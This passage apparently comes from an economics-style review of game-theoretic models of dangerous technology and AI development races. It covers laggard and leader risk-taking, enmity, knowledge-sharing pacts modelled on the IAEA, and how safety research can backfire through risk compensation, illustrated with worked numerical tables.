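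Before that point, a race that starts with one player ahead can be in only two states. In a gap, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In a tie, both are at level 2. The paper considers only Markov strategies, which depend on current knowledge levels and not on earlier events. A strategy therefore specifies what to do as the leader, as the laggard, and in a tie. The restriction rules out grudges and promises such as "I'll hold back as long as you do". The paper adopts it to focus on material facts that a policy might change, such as how bad it is to lose or the chance of an accident.

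Where several equilibria exist, the paper reports the least risky one. If even that equilibrium is dangerous, the actors can't remove the danger by coordinating on a different one.

### When waiting is stable

Suppose two tied players both plan to wait until one of them masters the technology. Each has an even chance of being the winner, so each expects −e/2. Now suppose one of them tries its low-capability version once and goes back to waiting if the attempt stalls. Let s₁ be the chance of a stall at capability level 1, and let p be the partial risk, the chance of a disaster when a player stays one level below its limit. The attempt gives

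−p − s₁e/2,

because a win is worth 0 and a stall returns the player to where it was. This is better than −e/2 when

e(1 − s₁) > 2p.

The paper calls 1 − s₁ "low-tech performance". It is the chance that an attempt at level 1 ends the race, in either a win or a disaster. In the running example it is 0.5 and p is 0.05, so waiting for mastery is stable only if enmity is 0.2 or less. At higher enmity, players who could have had a perfectly safe race start taking small risks to avoid losing it.

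### The laggard's choice

A laggard has no low-risk version to try, so any attempt carries the full risk, f (0.30 in the running example). But if it waits, the leader may win first.

If learning is too slow to matter, the laggard, whose attempt stalls as often as the leader's low-capability one, is choosing whose attempt is likely to settle the race. An attempt by the leader costs the laggard e whenever it wins and 1 whenever it causes a disaster. An attempt by the laggard costs it only f, because winning costs nothing. The laggard prefers to try when

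e(1 − s₁ − p) + p > f.

In the running example with e at 0.6, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.30, so the laggard would just barely choose to gamble. A laggard that cared less about losing would let the leader go ahead, whose version is safer. The inequality also shows why laggards don't gamble when the technology is weak. If 1 − s₁ is small, the leader's low-capability attempts seldom win, so the laggard loses little by letting them happen.

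If learning is faster, the laggard may catch up and gain access to safer versions, but the leader may also reach mastery, after which the laggard is certain to lose.

### The leader's reply

The leader's best choice depends on whether it expects the laggard to make an attempt. The leader's payoffs below use the running example, with e = 0.6 and the earlier continuation value of −0.3.

| Leader's choice | Laggard waits | Laggard attempts |
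|---|---|---|
| **Not deploying** | −0.30 | −0.57 |
| **Low** | −0.20 | −0.4275 |
| **High** | −0.315 | −0.3285 |

If the laggard waits, the leader does best with low capability. If the laggard attempts, high capability is better for the leader by about 0.10, so a reckless laggard makes the leader reckless too. The leader accepts a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster itself because otherwise a coin toss would decide who moves first, and the laggard's attempt is more likely to end in disaster than in victory.

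The leader chooses high capability against an attempting laggard only because doing so guarantees the first move. If a coin toss always decided the order, high capability would give the leader −0.453, which is worse than the −0.4275 from low capability, so the stronger version would not be worth its risk.

These payoffs show only how the leader would respond if the laggard gambled. With a continuation value of −0.3, the laggard wouldn't gamble, because against a low-capability leader it would get −0.47 by waiting and −0.54 by attempting. But −0.3 is too high for a laggard, since it is what a player expects from an even contest.

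If we solve the whole race with the 25 percent chance of learning used earlier, and suppose that the leader chooses low capability while the laggard waits, the laggard's continuation value falls to about −0.595. Waiting is then worth −0.617 and attempting −0.614, so the laggard attempts. The leader responds with high capability, and the laggard still prefers attempting to waiting even then. Both players in the running example therefore take the full risk in the full model, although the laggard's margin is tiny.

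### How enmity changes the race

Repeating the calculation at other levels of enmity produces every pattern the paper describes. The table gives the least risky equilibrium at each level, with everything else in the example unchanged. The last two columns give the chance that the race eventually ends in disaster, starting from a gap and from a tie. These illustrative figures do not appear in the paper.

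| Enmity (e) | Leader in a gap | Laggard in a gap | Tied players | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.10** | Waits | Waits | Wait | 0% | 0% |
| **0.30** | Waits | Waits | Low | 3.7% | 8.7% |
| **0.50** | Low | Waits | Low | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| **0.58** | Low | Waits | High | 11.1% | 31.5% |
| **0.60** | High | Attempts | High | 32.1% | 31.5% |

At moderate enmity, a gap is safer than a tie because at most one player takes risks. As enmity rises from 0.58 to 0.60, the laggard starts to gamble, and the risk from a gap nearly triples while the risk from a tie stays the same. Governments don't know their own enmity this precisely, and the jump is this abrupt only because the laggard has just two options. Still, it shows that the risk can depend heavily on whether the player with the worse technology decides to use it.

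The leader's switch to high capability against the attempting laggard barely changes the eventual risk of disaster, which is 32.1 percent with the switch and 32.3 percent if the leader stays at low capability. The switch makes each period more dangerous, but low capability leaves the race unsettled a quarter of the time, which gives the laggard more chances to cause a disaster. The switch mainly makes the leader win more often.

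At 0.58 the safer and reckless patterns are both equilibria. The reckless one carries the same 32.1 percent risk as at 0.60, and the players avoid it only if each expects the other to hold back. The table, like the paper, reports the safer one. By 0.60 the safer equilibrium has disappeared. Raising the full risk slightly, from 0.30 to 0.31, would restore it. The paper's Proposition 1 describes the reverse effect, in which making a technology safer makes the race more dangerous.

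Expectations about a tie also affect how players act before one. With enmity at 0.30, the leader waits even though the laggard might catch up, because tied players will choose low capability and a tie is therefore not very bad for the leader. If the leader expected tied players to choose high capability, it would deploy its own low-capability version immediately to try to win before the laggard caught up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes the same reasoning in its low-enmity chart, where the leader stops deploying once the most powerful version becomes dangerous enough to make tied players careful.

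The same link between states makes the first-shot rule more harmful over many periods than in one. If enmity is 0.6 but a coin toss always decides who moves first, tied players can settle on low capability. Catching up then becomes attractive enough that the laggard waits, so the leader also keeps to low capability. The eventual risk is 8.1 percent from a gap and 8.7 percent from a tie, about a quarter of the risk under the first-shot rule. The first-shot rule affects the laggard, even though the laggard can never outbid the leader, because the rule makes a tie so dangerous that catching up offers little relief.

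### Whether a gap is riskier than a tie

According to the paper, a race is most dangerous when one player is slightly behind, though people often assume the danger is greatest when the rivals are level. In its analogy with runners, those far behind give up, and those who are level may not want to risk being caught cheating, but a runner slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

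Proposition 2 in the paper divides races into three regions according to e(1 − s₁), the product of enmity and low-tech performance.

| Value of e(1 − s₁) | What happens | Riskier state |
|---|---|---|
| **At most 2p** | Everyone waits for mastery | Neither, since both risks are zero |
| **Above 2p, up to a threshold τ** | The laggard waits, and tied players choose low | Tie |
| **Above τ** | The laggard attempts at the limit of its knowledge, and tied players choose low | Gap |

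The lower boundary is the condition for stable waiting derived above. The paper doesn't give an exact formula for τ, but shows that it lies between 2p and 1 − s₂ − f + p, where s₂ is the chance of a stall at capability level 2. Since e is below 1, the product can exceed τ only if 1 − s₁ does. A very hostile laggard with nearly useless technology therefore stays in the middle region, and so does a laggard with good technology and little to fear from losing.

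The proposition requires the partial risk to be low and learning to be either slow enough or fast enough. The full risk must be low enough that a sufficiently hostile laggard will accept it, but high enough that tied players prefer their safer version. The running example violates the last condition because its tied players choose high capability once enmity reaches 0.58, so at 0.60 a gap is only slightly riskier than a tie.

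These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The paper proves that ties are also safer at high enmity and low-tech performance when the partial risk is large enough to stop tied players from deploying at all. In another case, both risks are so low that players deploy their most powerful version in every state. Catching up then reduces the danger without making anyone more careful, because it raises the chance that somebody wins or reaches mastery before a disaster. Numerical calculations over a wide range of other values support the same pattern, as long as the most powerful version is effective enough and not too much more dangerous than the safer one.

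A chart in the paper maps the three regions by plotting low-tech performance against enmity. It uses a full risk of 0.11, a partial risk of 0.01, a stall chance of 0.75 at capability level 2, and a 1 percent chance of learning each period. The boundary between the upper two regions slopes downward because greater enmity can make up for a less effective technology. With these settings, the model's restrictions keep low-tech performance between 0.11 and 0.15, so even the "effective" low-level technology fails to settle the race in most periods.

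The chart shows which state is riskier but not by how much. Applying the paper's equations to the vertical slice where low-tech performance is 0.13 gives these results.

| Enmity (e) | Risk from a gap | Risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 0.15** | 0% | 0% |
| **0.16 to 0.17** | 3.6% | 7.2% |
| **0.18 to 0.86** | 7.21% | 7.24% |
| **0.87 and above** | 44% | 7.2% |

In most of the region where the paper reports that a tie is riskier than a gap, the difference in risk is 0.03 percentage points. Learning is so slow there that careful attempts nearly always settle the race, and the same share of those attempts end in disaster whether one player makes them or both do. But when the laggard gambles, a gap is six times as risky as a tie. For these settings, the finding about reckless laggards matters far more than the finding that ties can be riskier.

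### Other models of catching up

Researchers studying contests without a shared disaster also find that players take more risks when they are behind. Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, model two players who can change how variable their progress is but not its average speed. Patient players choose safety when far enough ahead and risk when far enough behind. Under a further condition, both also take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

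*Hail Mary Pass* (Liu 2023) adds the choice to quit. Two contestants pay a running cost to stay in, and at any moment only the leader can win the prize. Each can advance at a steady rate or take a gamble that may move it forward or back. A follower that falls too far behind drops out. Until then it always gambles, however poor the gamble is on average, because steady progress would never close the gap. If the gamble is moderately favorable, the leader also gambles when the follower is close to dropping out, hoping to drive it out.

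The leader in the running example chooses high capability because it, too, wants to end the contest before the laggard can act. But the leader in Liu's model is protecting a prize, while a leader facing a shared disaster is also protecting itself from the laggard's mistakes. A contestant that drops out of an ordinary contest loses nothing more, whereas a laggard that waits here still suffers if the leader wins or causes a disaster. Giving up is therefore less attractive than in an ordinary contest, and the reckless response is more likely.

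In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where only the more capable firm creates danger, a follower's haste is harmless and can even help. In their equilibrium with restraint, the follower races at full speed until it draws level. A leader that has passed the safety threshold pauses until its rival or the threshold catches up, unless it is too far past, in which case it never stops. Once the firms are level and within the threshold, they advance together at a safe pace. If the follower were slower, the leader would have to wait longer, which would make restraint less attractive.

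The two models give opposite accounts of the laggard because they disagree about whether a less advanced system can cause a catastrophe.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found some behavioral evidence that falling behind encourages risk-taking, in an exploratory analysis of a race with private risk.

### If mastery is not safe

Assuming that level 3 is perfectly safe may make patience seem more attractive than it really is. In an extension, the paper treats level 3 like the other levels. Deploying at the limit of one's knowledge is then just as dangerous as before, though more likely to succeed. A player can still reduce the risk by deploying a less powerful version.

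With three risky levels, a race can have a small gap or a large one. When enmity and low-tech performance are both high, a large gap is more dangerous than a small gap or a tie. When either is low, a large gap is the safest of the three. The main finding about laggards therefore doesn't depend on a safe finish line. But the lower boundary in Proposition 2 does, because two players can avoid all risk by waiting only if one of them will eventually be able to win without risk.

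### Three or more racers

With three players, the paper can compare different kinds of gap. The results again depend on enmity and low-tech performance.

| Enmity and low-tech performance | Safest distribution of knowledge |
|---|---|
| **Either is relatively low** | One leader at level 2 and two laggards at level 1 |
| **Both are intermediate** | Sometimes two leaders and one laggard |
| **Both are high** | All three tied at level 2 |

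The paper supports these comparisons with numerical examples, so the middle case is possible but not a general rule. It also reports that both of its main propositions hold with more than two players.

This extension deals more with how knowledge is spread among a given number of players than with the effect of adding players. The paper offers only a suspicion that adding players is dangerous, at least where rivals can easily obtain each other's secrets. Two equal powers may hold back because each has a good chance of winning safely later, and that chance shrinks as the number of rivals grows.

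The condition for stable waiting supports this suspicion. If n tied players all wait for mastery, each wins with probability 1/n and expects −e(n − 1)/n. A single low-capability attempt is then worthwhile when

e(1 − s₁) > pn/(n − 1).

In the running example, waiting is stable up to an enmity of 0.20 with two players, 0.15 with three and about 0.11 with ten. The first few extra players cause most of the drop, and the limit never falls below 0.10. The calculation gives only the level of enmity at which players start taking risks, not how large the risk becomes above that level.

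Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, but their result comes from the shift of resources from safety to speed described earlier. Players in the 2022 model have no resources to divide between the two, so the extra danger in that model comes only from their growing impatience.

### What the model leaves out

The paper notes that its model measures knowledge in whole levels, so it can compare a gap with a tie but not a wide gap with a narrowing one. According to the paper, caution probably grows as the gap shrinks, so rivals may become careful before they are exactly level.

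A more serious limit is that nobody in the model wins just by pulling far enough ahead for the rival to give up. Even a player that is behind can win outright, and two players who are level can still produce a decisive winner. According to the paper, races in which the laggard can quit would probably work quite differently, with the most corner-cutting near the point where it would do so. The paper cites Hörner's *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (2004), in which two firms keep innovating against each other. There too, competition is not generally fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm invests when it is far enough ahead to secure a lasting lead, and when it is behind and at risk of staying there.

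Research in the 2022 model also has no cost, and players can't speed it up. If staying in the race were expensive, a state might deploy a dangerous technology just to stop paying to compete. According to the paper, this is unlikely in most cases, because states can rarely devote large parts of their economies to research and usually have other ways to seek an advantage.

The paper warns against applying, as a general rule, either of two policies its results could suggest for other countries: helping a frustrated laggard catch up, or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard stops trying. Its concern is that help that turns a harmless laggard into a capable one could greatly increase the danger. It suggests that reducing enmity, or persuading both sides not to deploy a particularly risky technology, may work better.

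The running example supports that preference. When enmity is 0.6 and the players start at the reckless gap, bringing the laggard level with the leader lowers the eventual risk only from 32.1 to 31.5 percent, because tied players are reckless too. Reducing enmity to 0.5 instead lowers the risk to 8.1 percent without changing what either player knows.

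## Paying for research to gain or keep a lead

Players in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can't pay to learn faster, but real laboratories and governments can. The most a player would pay for a step in knowledge is the amount by which it raises the player's expected payoff. Comparing each side's expected payoffs when there is a knowledge gap and when the players are tied therefore shows what research is worth to that side. Payoffs are scaled so that paying 1 is as bad as a disaster.

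### Staying ahead, drawing level and overtaking

In the running example, with enmity (e) at 0.6 and the continuation value fixed at −0.3, a leader at knowledge level 2 does best to choose low capability while a laggard at level 1 waits. The leader expects a payoff of −0.20 and the laggard −0.47. If the laggard moves up to level 2, the players are tied. Under the first-shot rule, both choose high capability and get −0.5205. Under the random-order rule, they can settle on low capability and get −0.3525.

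| | First-shot rule | Random-order rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader stays ahead instead of being level** | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| **Laggard draws level** | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| **Laggard trades places with the leader** | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Under the first-shot rule, the leader would pay up to 0.32, about a third of the cost of a disaster, to stop the laggard from catching up. The laggard would turn down the extra knowledge even if it were free. Even if it ignored what it had learned, the leader would see that it had learned it and would switch to high capability.

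The laggard benefits only from overtaking the leader. Trading places with the leader would gain it 0.27. With three knowledge levels, passing a leader at level 2 means reaching full mastery, which is worth even more (0.47). Drawing level is unlikely to lead to mastery later, because when two tied players choose high capability, the race remains unsettled only 0.25 percent of the time.

### Safer versions and stronger versions

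Moving from level 1 to level 2 gives a player two kinds of knowledge. One makes the low-capability version safer, cutting its chance of disaster from 0.30 to 0.05. The other lets the player build the high-capability version, which can take the first shot. If the laggard could learn one without the other, its payoffs would be as follows, taking the safer equilibrium where there are two.

| What the laggard learns | First-shot rule | Random-order rule |
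|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | −0.4700 | −0.4700 |
| **Only how to make low capability safer** | −0.7000 | −0.3525 |
| **Only how to build high capability** | −0.5205 | −0.5205 |
| **Both** | −0.5205 | −0.3525 |

A laggard with a safer low-capability version always does better by deploying it than by waiting. Under the first-shot rule, the leader responds by choosing high capability to make sure it goes first, and the laggard ends up far worse off than when it knew less. Under the random-order rule, the leader doesn't find high capability worth the risk, so both players choose low capability and the laggard gains 0.12.

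The rule for who moves first therefore changes which research a laggard would fund. If a coin flip decides the order, the laggard would pay for safety research but not for capability research. If the more capable actor moves first, the laggard would pay for neither on its own, but once it had the safer version, it would pay up to 0.18 to be able to match the leader's capability.

### When the players look further ahead

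These figures use the same continuation value for the laggard as for everyone else, which is too high. The next table shows results from solving the whole race, with a 25 percent chance of learning after each unsettled period and the least risky equilibrium in each case. The last two columns show what the leader would pay to stay ahead and what the laggard would pay to draw level.

| | Leader | Laggard | Tied player | Staying ahead | Drawing level |
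|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First-shot rule, e = 0.58** | −0.137 | −0.601 | −0.514 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| **First-shot rule, e = 0.60** | −0.328 | −0.721 | −0.521 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| **Random-order rule, e = 0.60** | −0.117 | −0.597 | −0.361 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Drawing level now benefits the laggard in every row, so the earlier loss of 0.05 came from the fixed continuation value. At 0.58, the leader still has about four times as much at stake as the laggard. At 0.60, the laggard gambles instead of waiting and the leader responds with high capability, which makes both positions much worse. The two players would then pay about the same for research.

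The first-shot rule can raise or lower the value of research. At 0.60, both players would pay less for research than under the random-order rule, because the race is dangerous whether or not they are level. At 0.58, the first-shot rule makes the leader willing to pay more to stay ahead and the laggard willing to pay less to catch up. Under the random-order rule, staying ahead would be worth 0.24 and drawing level 0.23.

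### When a small lead ends a patent race

Economists in the 1980s studied similar questions about patents. In a patent race, the runner-up gets nothing, and everyone pays for their research whether they win or lose, as in an all-pay auction.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms whose chance of making a discovery rises with the time they have already spent on research. Neither firm can speed up its research. A firm pursuing the patent alone would expect to profit, but if both pursued it to the end, both would expect to lose money. Under these conditions, even the smallest head start for one firm drives the other out of the race.

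The firm that started earlier will be the first to have enough experience to profit from staying in the race even if its rival stays in too. From then on it will never quit, so the follower would have to. Both firms can foresee this, so the follower never starts, even though it could have won by luck. This is called ε-preemption, where ε stands for an arbitrarily small lead.

The argument fails if the follower can leapfrog the leader. The follower might get lucky in an early stage of the research, or it might speed up before the leader notices. In the paper's model of the second possibility, firms advance toward a finish line in whole steps. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than double the cost, and it sees its rival's progress only afterward. If both finish in the same period, the firm that has gone further gets the patent, a rule much like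 the first-shot rule, and a coin toss decides exact ties.

Suppose the patent is worth 10, one step costs 1 and two steps cost 3. If both firms are one step from the finish, each takes two steps, though one would be enough, because neither wants to lose the patent to a rival that has gone further. Each expects 10/2 − 3 = 2. If one firm is one step away and the other is two, the leader expects 7 and the follower 0. Staying ahead is therefore worth 5 to the leader, half the value of the patent, while drawing level is worth only 2 to the follower. The follower tries to catch up 40 percent of the time and otherwise quits. A follower two steps behind always quits.

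As firms learn of each other's progress more quickly, the follower has to be closer to keep competing, and in the limit any lead is enough to make it drop out. Secrecy also helps the laggard in the running example. With the continuation value fixed at −0.3, a laggard that drew level without the leader noticing could choose high capability while the leader still chose low. It would gain about 0.15, whereas it would lose 0.05 if the leader knew.

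*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) analyzes a related model without randomness, in which the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on how much each player values the prize, how patient and efficient it is, and how far it starts from the finish.

Followers are more persistent when progress is uncertain. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes more effort than the follower, and both try harder as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports the same pattern in a two-stage patent race.

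The running example follows this pattern at 0.58, where the leader has more to gain from research than the laggard, but not at 0.60. Being ahead doesn't protect the leader as it would in a patent race, where the leader can relax once a follower quits. Here, the laggard may still deploy the dangerous version it already has.

The value of a lead depends on how dangerous a tie would be, and a leader may even give its lead away. In one example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead is exactly at the safety threshold. If its rival will keep racing after drawing level, the leader keeps its lead, because racing at once is worth 0.3448 to it per unit of initial profit, against 0.3396 for slowing down to let the rival catch up. If the rival will instead slow down once they are level, the leader prefers to let it catch up.

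### One budget for speed and safety

In the 2022 model, each level of knowledge brings both safer and stronger technology, so a laggard can't choose between them. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead divide a fixed budget between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect a negative payoff from achieving AGI.

If every firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether conditional doom risk (the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives) rises or falls depends on the same cutoff. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, extra resources may improve safety, especially when there are few firms, because firms can then invest in safety as well as capability. In a concentrated industry, a limit on computing power could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous.

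Dziuda, one of the researchers, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the model, a public project that puts safety ahead of speed may also help, because it could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Both suggestions assume that developers would spend some of the extra money on safety, but they may prefer to spend it on power if the first shot is valuable enough.

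### What the leader could offer a laggard

A laggard that promised to stop could make both players better off. In the running example at 0.60, the full solution gives the leader −0.328 and the laggard −0.721. If the laggard gave up both learning and deploying, the leader would have no reason to take any risk and could wait for full mastery, winning safely for a payoff of 0. The laggard would lose for certain, but its payoff would rise to −0.60, and the chance of disaster would fall from 32 percent to zero.

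The laggard would be tempted to break its promise. If it continued learning while the leader waited, it would get about −0.57, which is 0.03 more than it would get by keeping the promise. The leader gains about 0.33 from the deal and could easily make up that difference, but the laggard needs a reason to believe that the leader will keep its side of the bargain.

The deal also depends on patience, because the leader's payoff of 0 assumes that the leader loses nothing by waiting. Tan cites work by Growiec and Prettner (2025) suggesting that as existential risk rises, people become more impatient and invest less in projects that would reduce that risk.

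Stafford and Trager study a deal in which the laggard stops its research and the leader shares knowledge in return. In their model, two states do research that brings useful discoveries, sometimes causes failures that harm both, and may eventually lead to a transformative form of AI that decides the race. Under the deal, whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them never changes. The leader shares nothing after the final breakthrough. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently.

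The leader is then certain to win, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer failures because only one state experiments and the laggard receives only technology the leader has already tested.

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay idle, but a deal with ongoing payments can fail. While the laggard is idle, the leader pulls further ahead and has less to fear from a renewed race, so it will pay less and less. If a laggard far enough behind would give up anyway, the leader will eventually stop paying. The laggard foresees this and plans to resume racing before then. The leader foresees that and stops paying even sooner. This reasoning repeats back to the start, so neither side agrees to the deal. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

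Sharing knowledge avoids this problem by keeping the laggard close enough to remain a threat. Stafford and Trager find that a deal to share knowledge can work when one based on money would fail, if discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is probably far off. Money can still work when discoveries are rare, and in some cases it is the only kind of deal that works.

### Why the gap can be too small or too large

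When ordinary discoveries aren't very valuable, a pact is easiest if the laggard has no hope of winning, which Stafford and Trager call the Hopeless Laggard effect. When those discoveries are more valuable, a pact may be possible only if the gap between leader and laggard is intermediate, which they call the Goldilocks effect.

In the paper's main example, a period of research costs 1 and brings a discovery 40 percent of the time. One discovery in ten is the final breakthrough. Each discovery is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, or 0.45 to each state if both have it. A state's research also causes failures that reduce each state's payoff by an average of 0.25 per period. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 4 in every later period. Each period counts for 5 percent less than the one before, so 1 per period from the next period on is worth 19 today.

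With these values, even a laggard that can never win will keep doing research if there is no pact. Each period of research costs it 1.25, including its own failures, and brings an expected benefit of 0.4 × 0.45 × 19 = 3.42, so the leader can't just wait for it to give up.

If the leader is so far ahead that it can't lose, it gains 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 by withholding one discovery that it owes the laggard. The race that follows reduces its payoff by only about 6.4, through the laggard's failures and slightly faster learning, so the leader would break the pact. It keeps the pact only if the laggard is close enough to have a real chance of winning, because the difference between winning and losing is 5 per period, or 95 in total.

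When the laggard is very close to the leader, it would rather try to win than accept the leader's older discoveries. Stafford and Trager find that the laggard rejects the pact at a gap of one discovery and the leader rejects it at three or more, so both accept it only at a gap of two.

If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, there is no gap at which both the leader and the laggard will accept the pact. The laggard would accept it at any gap, but the leader won't keep sharing because it has too little to lose from a race. Raising the stakes can therefore make cooperation easier, because it gives the leader a reason to share with a laggard that is further behind.

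Whether a pact works also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. By the same arithmetic, which is not in the paper, a laggard with no hope of catching up would stop doing research even without a pact if a discovery were worth less than about 0.33 per period. Between 0.33 and 0.5, it would continue without a pact, but even a leader that was far ahead would keep sharing to avoid the laggard's failures. Above 0.5, a leader that far ahead would break the pact, so a pact works only if the gap is not too large. If discoveries are valuable enough, no pact works at any gap.

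### Cheating, and the nuclear precedent

Either side might cheat in secret. In one extension by Stafford and Trager, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research and finds out only if a failure reveals it. The pact can still hold if the breakthrough is far off or failures are damaging enough. In another extension, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares them one at a time on a fixed schedule. That pact can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has run out of discoveries to share from one that is cheating.

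The paper's title, *The IAEA Solution*, refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building weapons. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. Many other countries objected to giving up the weapons without getting anything in return. The United Nations General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968, after the superpowers added articles protecting and promoting access to peaceful nuclear technology.

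Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in this history. Several countries were close enough to a bomb to be worth bargaining with, but most were not so close that they preferred to build one. The case supports the idea that countries will trade restraint for technology, but it is weaker evidence on whether such trades are safe. Some studies cited in the paper find that civilian assistance makes countries more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although one of them also finds that joining the treaty makes them less likely to do so. The historian Dane Swango doubts that the United States saw the treaty as such a bargain.

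### Sharing everything

The pact deliberately preserves the gap, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* considers the opposite policy, in which every laboratory immediately publishes everything it learns about capability. In its illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule limiting research would extend this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 percent.

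If the laboratories published all their research immediately, they would slow to the same pace even without the rule. None could get ahead, and because each laboratory's research would advance all of them, each would bear the full danger it added. The paper notes that real publication falls short of this because laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

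In the running example, full sharing would turn a gap into a tie and, at an enmity of 0.58, raise the eventual risk of disaster from 11.1 to 31.5 percent. Laboratories in the publication model choose only how much research to do, so they have nothing to compete over once they share the results, but under the first-shot rule, players with identical knowledge can still compete to go first.

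## How safety research changes the race

Research can also make a technology safer without making it more powerful. When it lowers the full risk (the danger of deploying a player's most powerful version), each deployment of that version becomes less dangerous, but players that had deployed a safer version, or nothing, may now deploy their most powerful one. The race becomes more dangerous if these extra deployments cause more disasters than the safety improvement prevents.

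### Risk compensation

Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, as when a driver speeds because the car has better brakes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* distinguishes this from moral hazard, in which someone takes more risk because another party now bears the harm, as when a driver speeds because an insurer will pay for any crash. Players in a technology race already impose part of their risk on each other, but safety research changes only how likely the harm is, not how they share it.

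Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes risk compensation from crowding out, in which a laboratory does less safety work of its own because outsiders are doing more. The post cites a 1975 study by Peltzman, which concluded that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, and notes that the evidence seems especially strong in NASCAR stock-car racing. Many other studies found little or no compensation. Trammell suspects that they miss some of it because drivers need time to notice that their cars have become safer.

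### Thresholds in the 2022 model

Proposition 1 in *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes two players tied at knowledge level 2. If the partial risk is low enough, and low-capability attempts are neither too likely nor too unlikely to end the race, there is a threshold for the full risk. Below the threshold, the overall risk of disaster rises with the full risk. At the threshold, the players stop using their most powerful version, so the overall risk drops and stays constant from there on. A safety improvement that lowers the full risk from just above the threshold to just below it therefore makes the race more dangerous.

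The running example shows where the threshold comes from. With enmity (e) at 0.3 and a 25 percent chance of learning after each period, two tied players that both choose low capability expect about −0.224 each. If the full risk is f, a player that switches alone to high capability expects about

−f − 0.014,

because it goes first and rarely stalls, so almost its only worry is causing a disaster itself. It holds back if f is above 0.21. At that point the eventual risk of disaster is 8.7 percent if both players choose low capability and 22.1 percent if both choose high.

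The paper proves the proposition only for ties, but its numerical calculations suggest that it also holds when one player is ahead. Two charts, for enmities of 0.3 and 0.6, plot the overall risk from a gap against the full risk. Solving the paper's equations with the charts' settings gives these figures for the least risky equilibrium.

| Enmity (e) | Full risk | Leader | Laggard | Tied players | Overall risk from a gap |
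|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 5% to 17.1% | High | Attempts | High | Rises from 5.3% to 18.3% |
| **0.3** | 17.1% to 21.0% | Low | Waits | High | Rises from 9.3% to 9.8% |
| **0.3** | Above 21.0% | Waits | Waits | Low | 3.7% |
| **0.6** | 5% to 30.5% | High | Attempts | High | Rises from 5.3% to 32.7% |
| **0.6** | 30.5% to 33.7% | Low | Waits | High | Rises from 11.1% to 11.6% |
| **0.6** | Above 33.7% | Low | Waits | Low | 8.1% |

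Suppose enmity is 0.3 and the full risk starts at 22 percent. Nobody risks a disaster unless the laggard catches up, and the overall risk is 3.7 percent. If researchers cut the full risk to 20 percent, tied players start choosing high capability. The leader then no longer wants to wait and risk a tie, so it deploys its low-capability version, and the overall risk rises to 9.7 percent. A further cut to 16 percent also tempts the laggard to gamble, which leads the leader to choose high capability, and the overall risk reaches 17.1 percent.

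From there, every improvement lowers the overall risk, because all the players are already using the most powerful version they can build. But even if the full risk fell to 5 percent, the same as the partial risk, the overall risk would be 5.3 percent, still higher than where it started. In this race, making only the most powerful versions safer, down to that limit, would not make up for the players' lost restraint.

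With enmity at 0.6, the drops come at higher levels of full risk, because players that are more averse to losing accept more danger. The worst case is also worse, with the overall risk nearly tripling from 11.2 to 32.1 percent when the full risk falls from 31 to 30 percent. But safety research also starts to help sooner, since any improvement below 30.5 percent lowers the overall risk, and a player that starts above 33.7 percent ends up better off once the full risk is below about 7.6 percent. The running example, at 30 percent, is just inside the range where further research helps.

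The paper concludes that safety research is most reliably useful between bitter rivals, who are already reckless, and most likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who could still become less cautious. In the model, greater enmity never lowers the overall risk, so this isn't a reason to prefer bitter rivals.

### How much the first-shot rule contributes

Risk compensation would occur in the running example even if a coin toss always decided whose attempt took effect first. The table shows the threshold of full risk below which tied players give up low capability. The figures in parentheses show the eventual risk of disaster just after they do so.

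| | e = 0.3 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| **First-shot rule** | 21.0% (22.1%) | 33.7% (35.4%) |
| **Random-order rule** | 16.3% (17.1%) | 24.6% (25.9%) |

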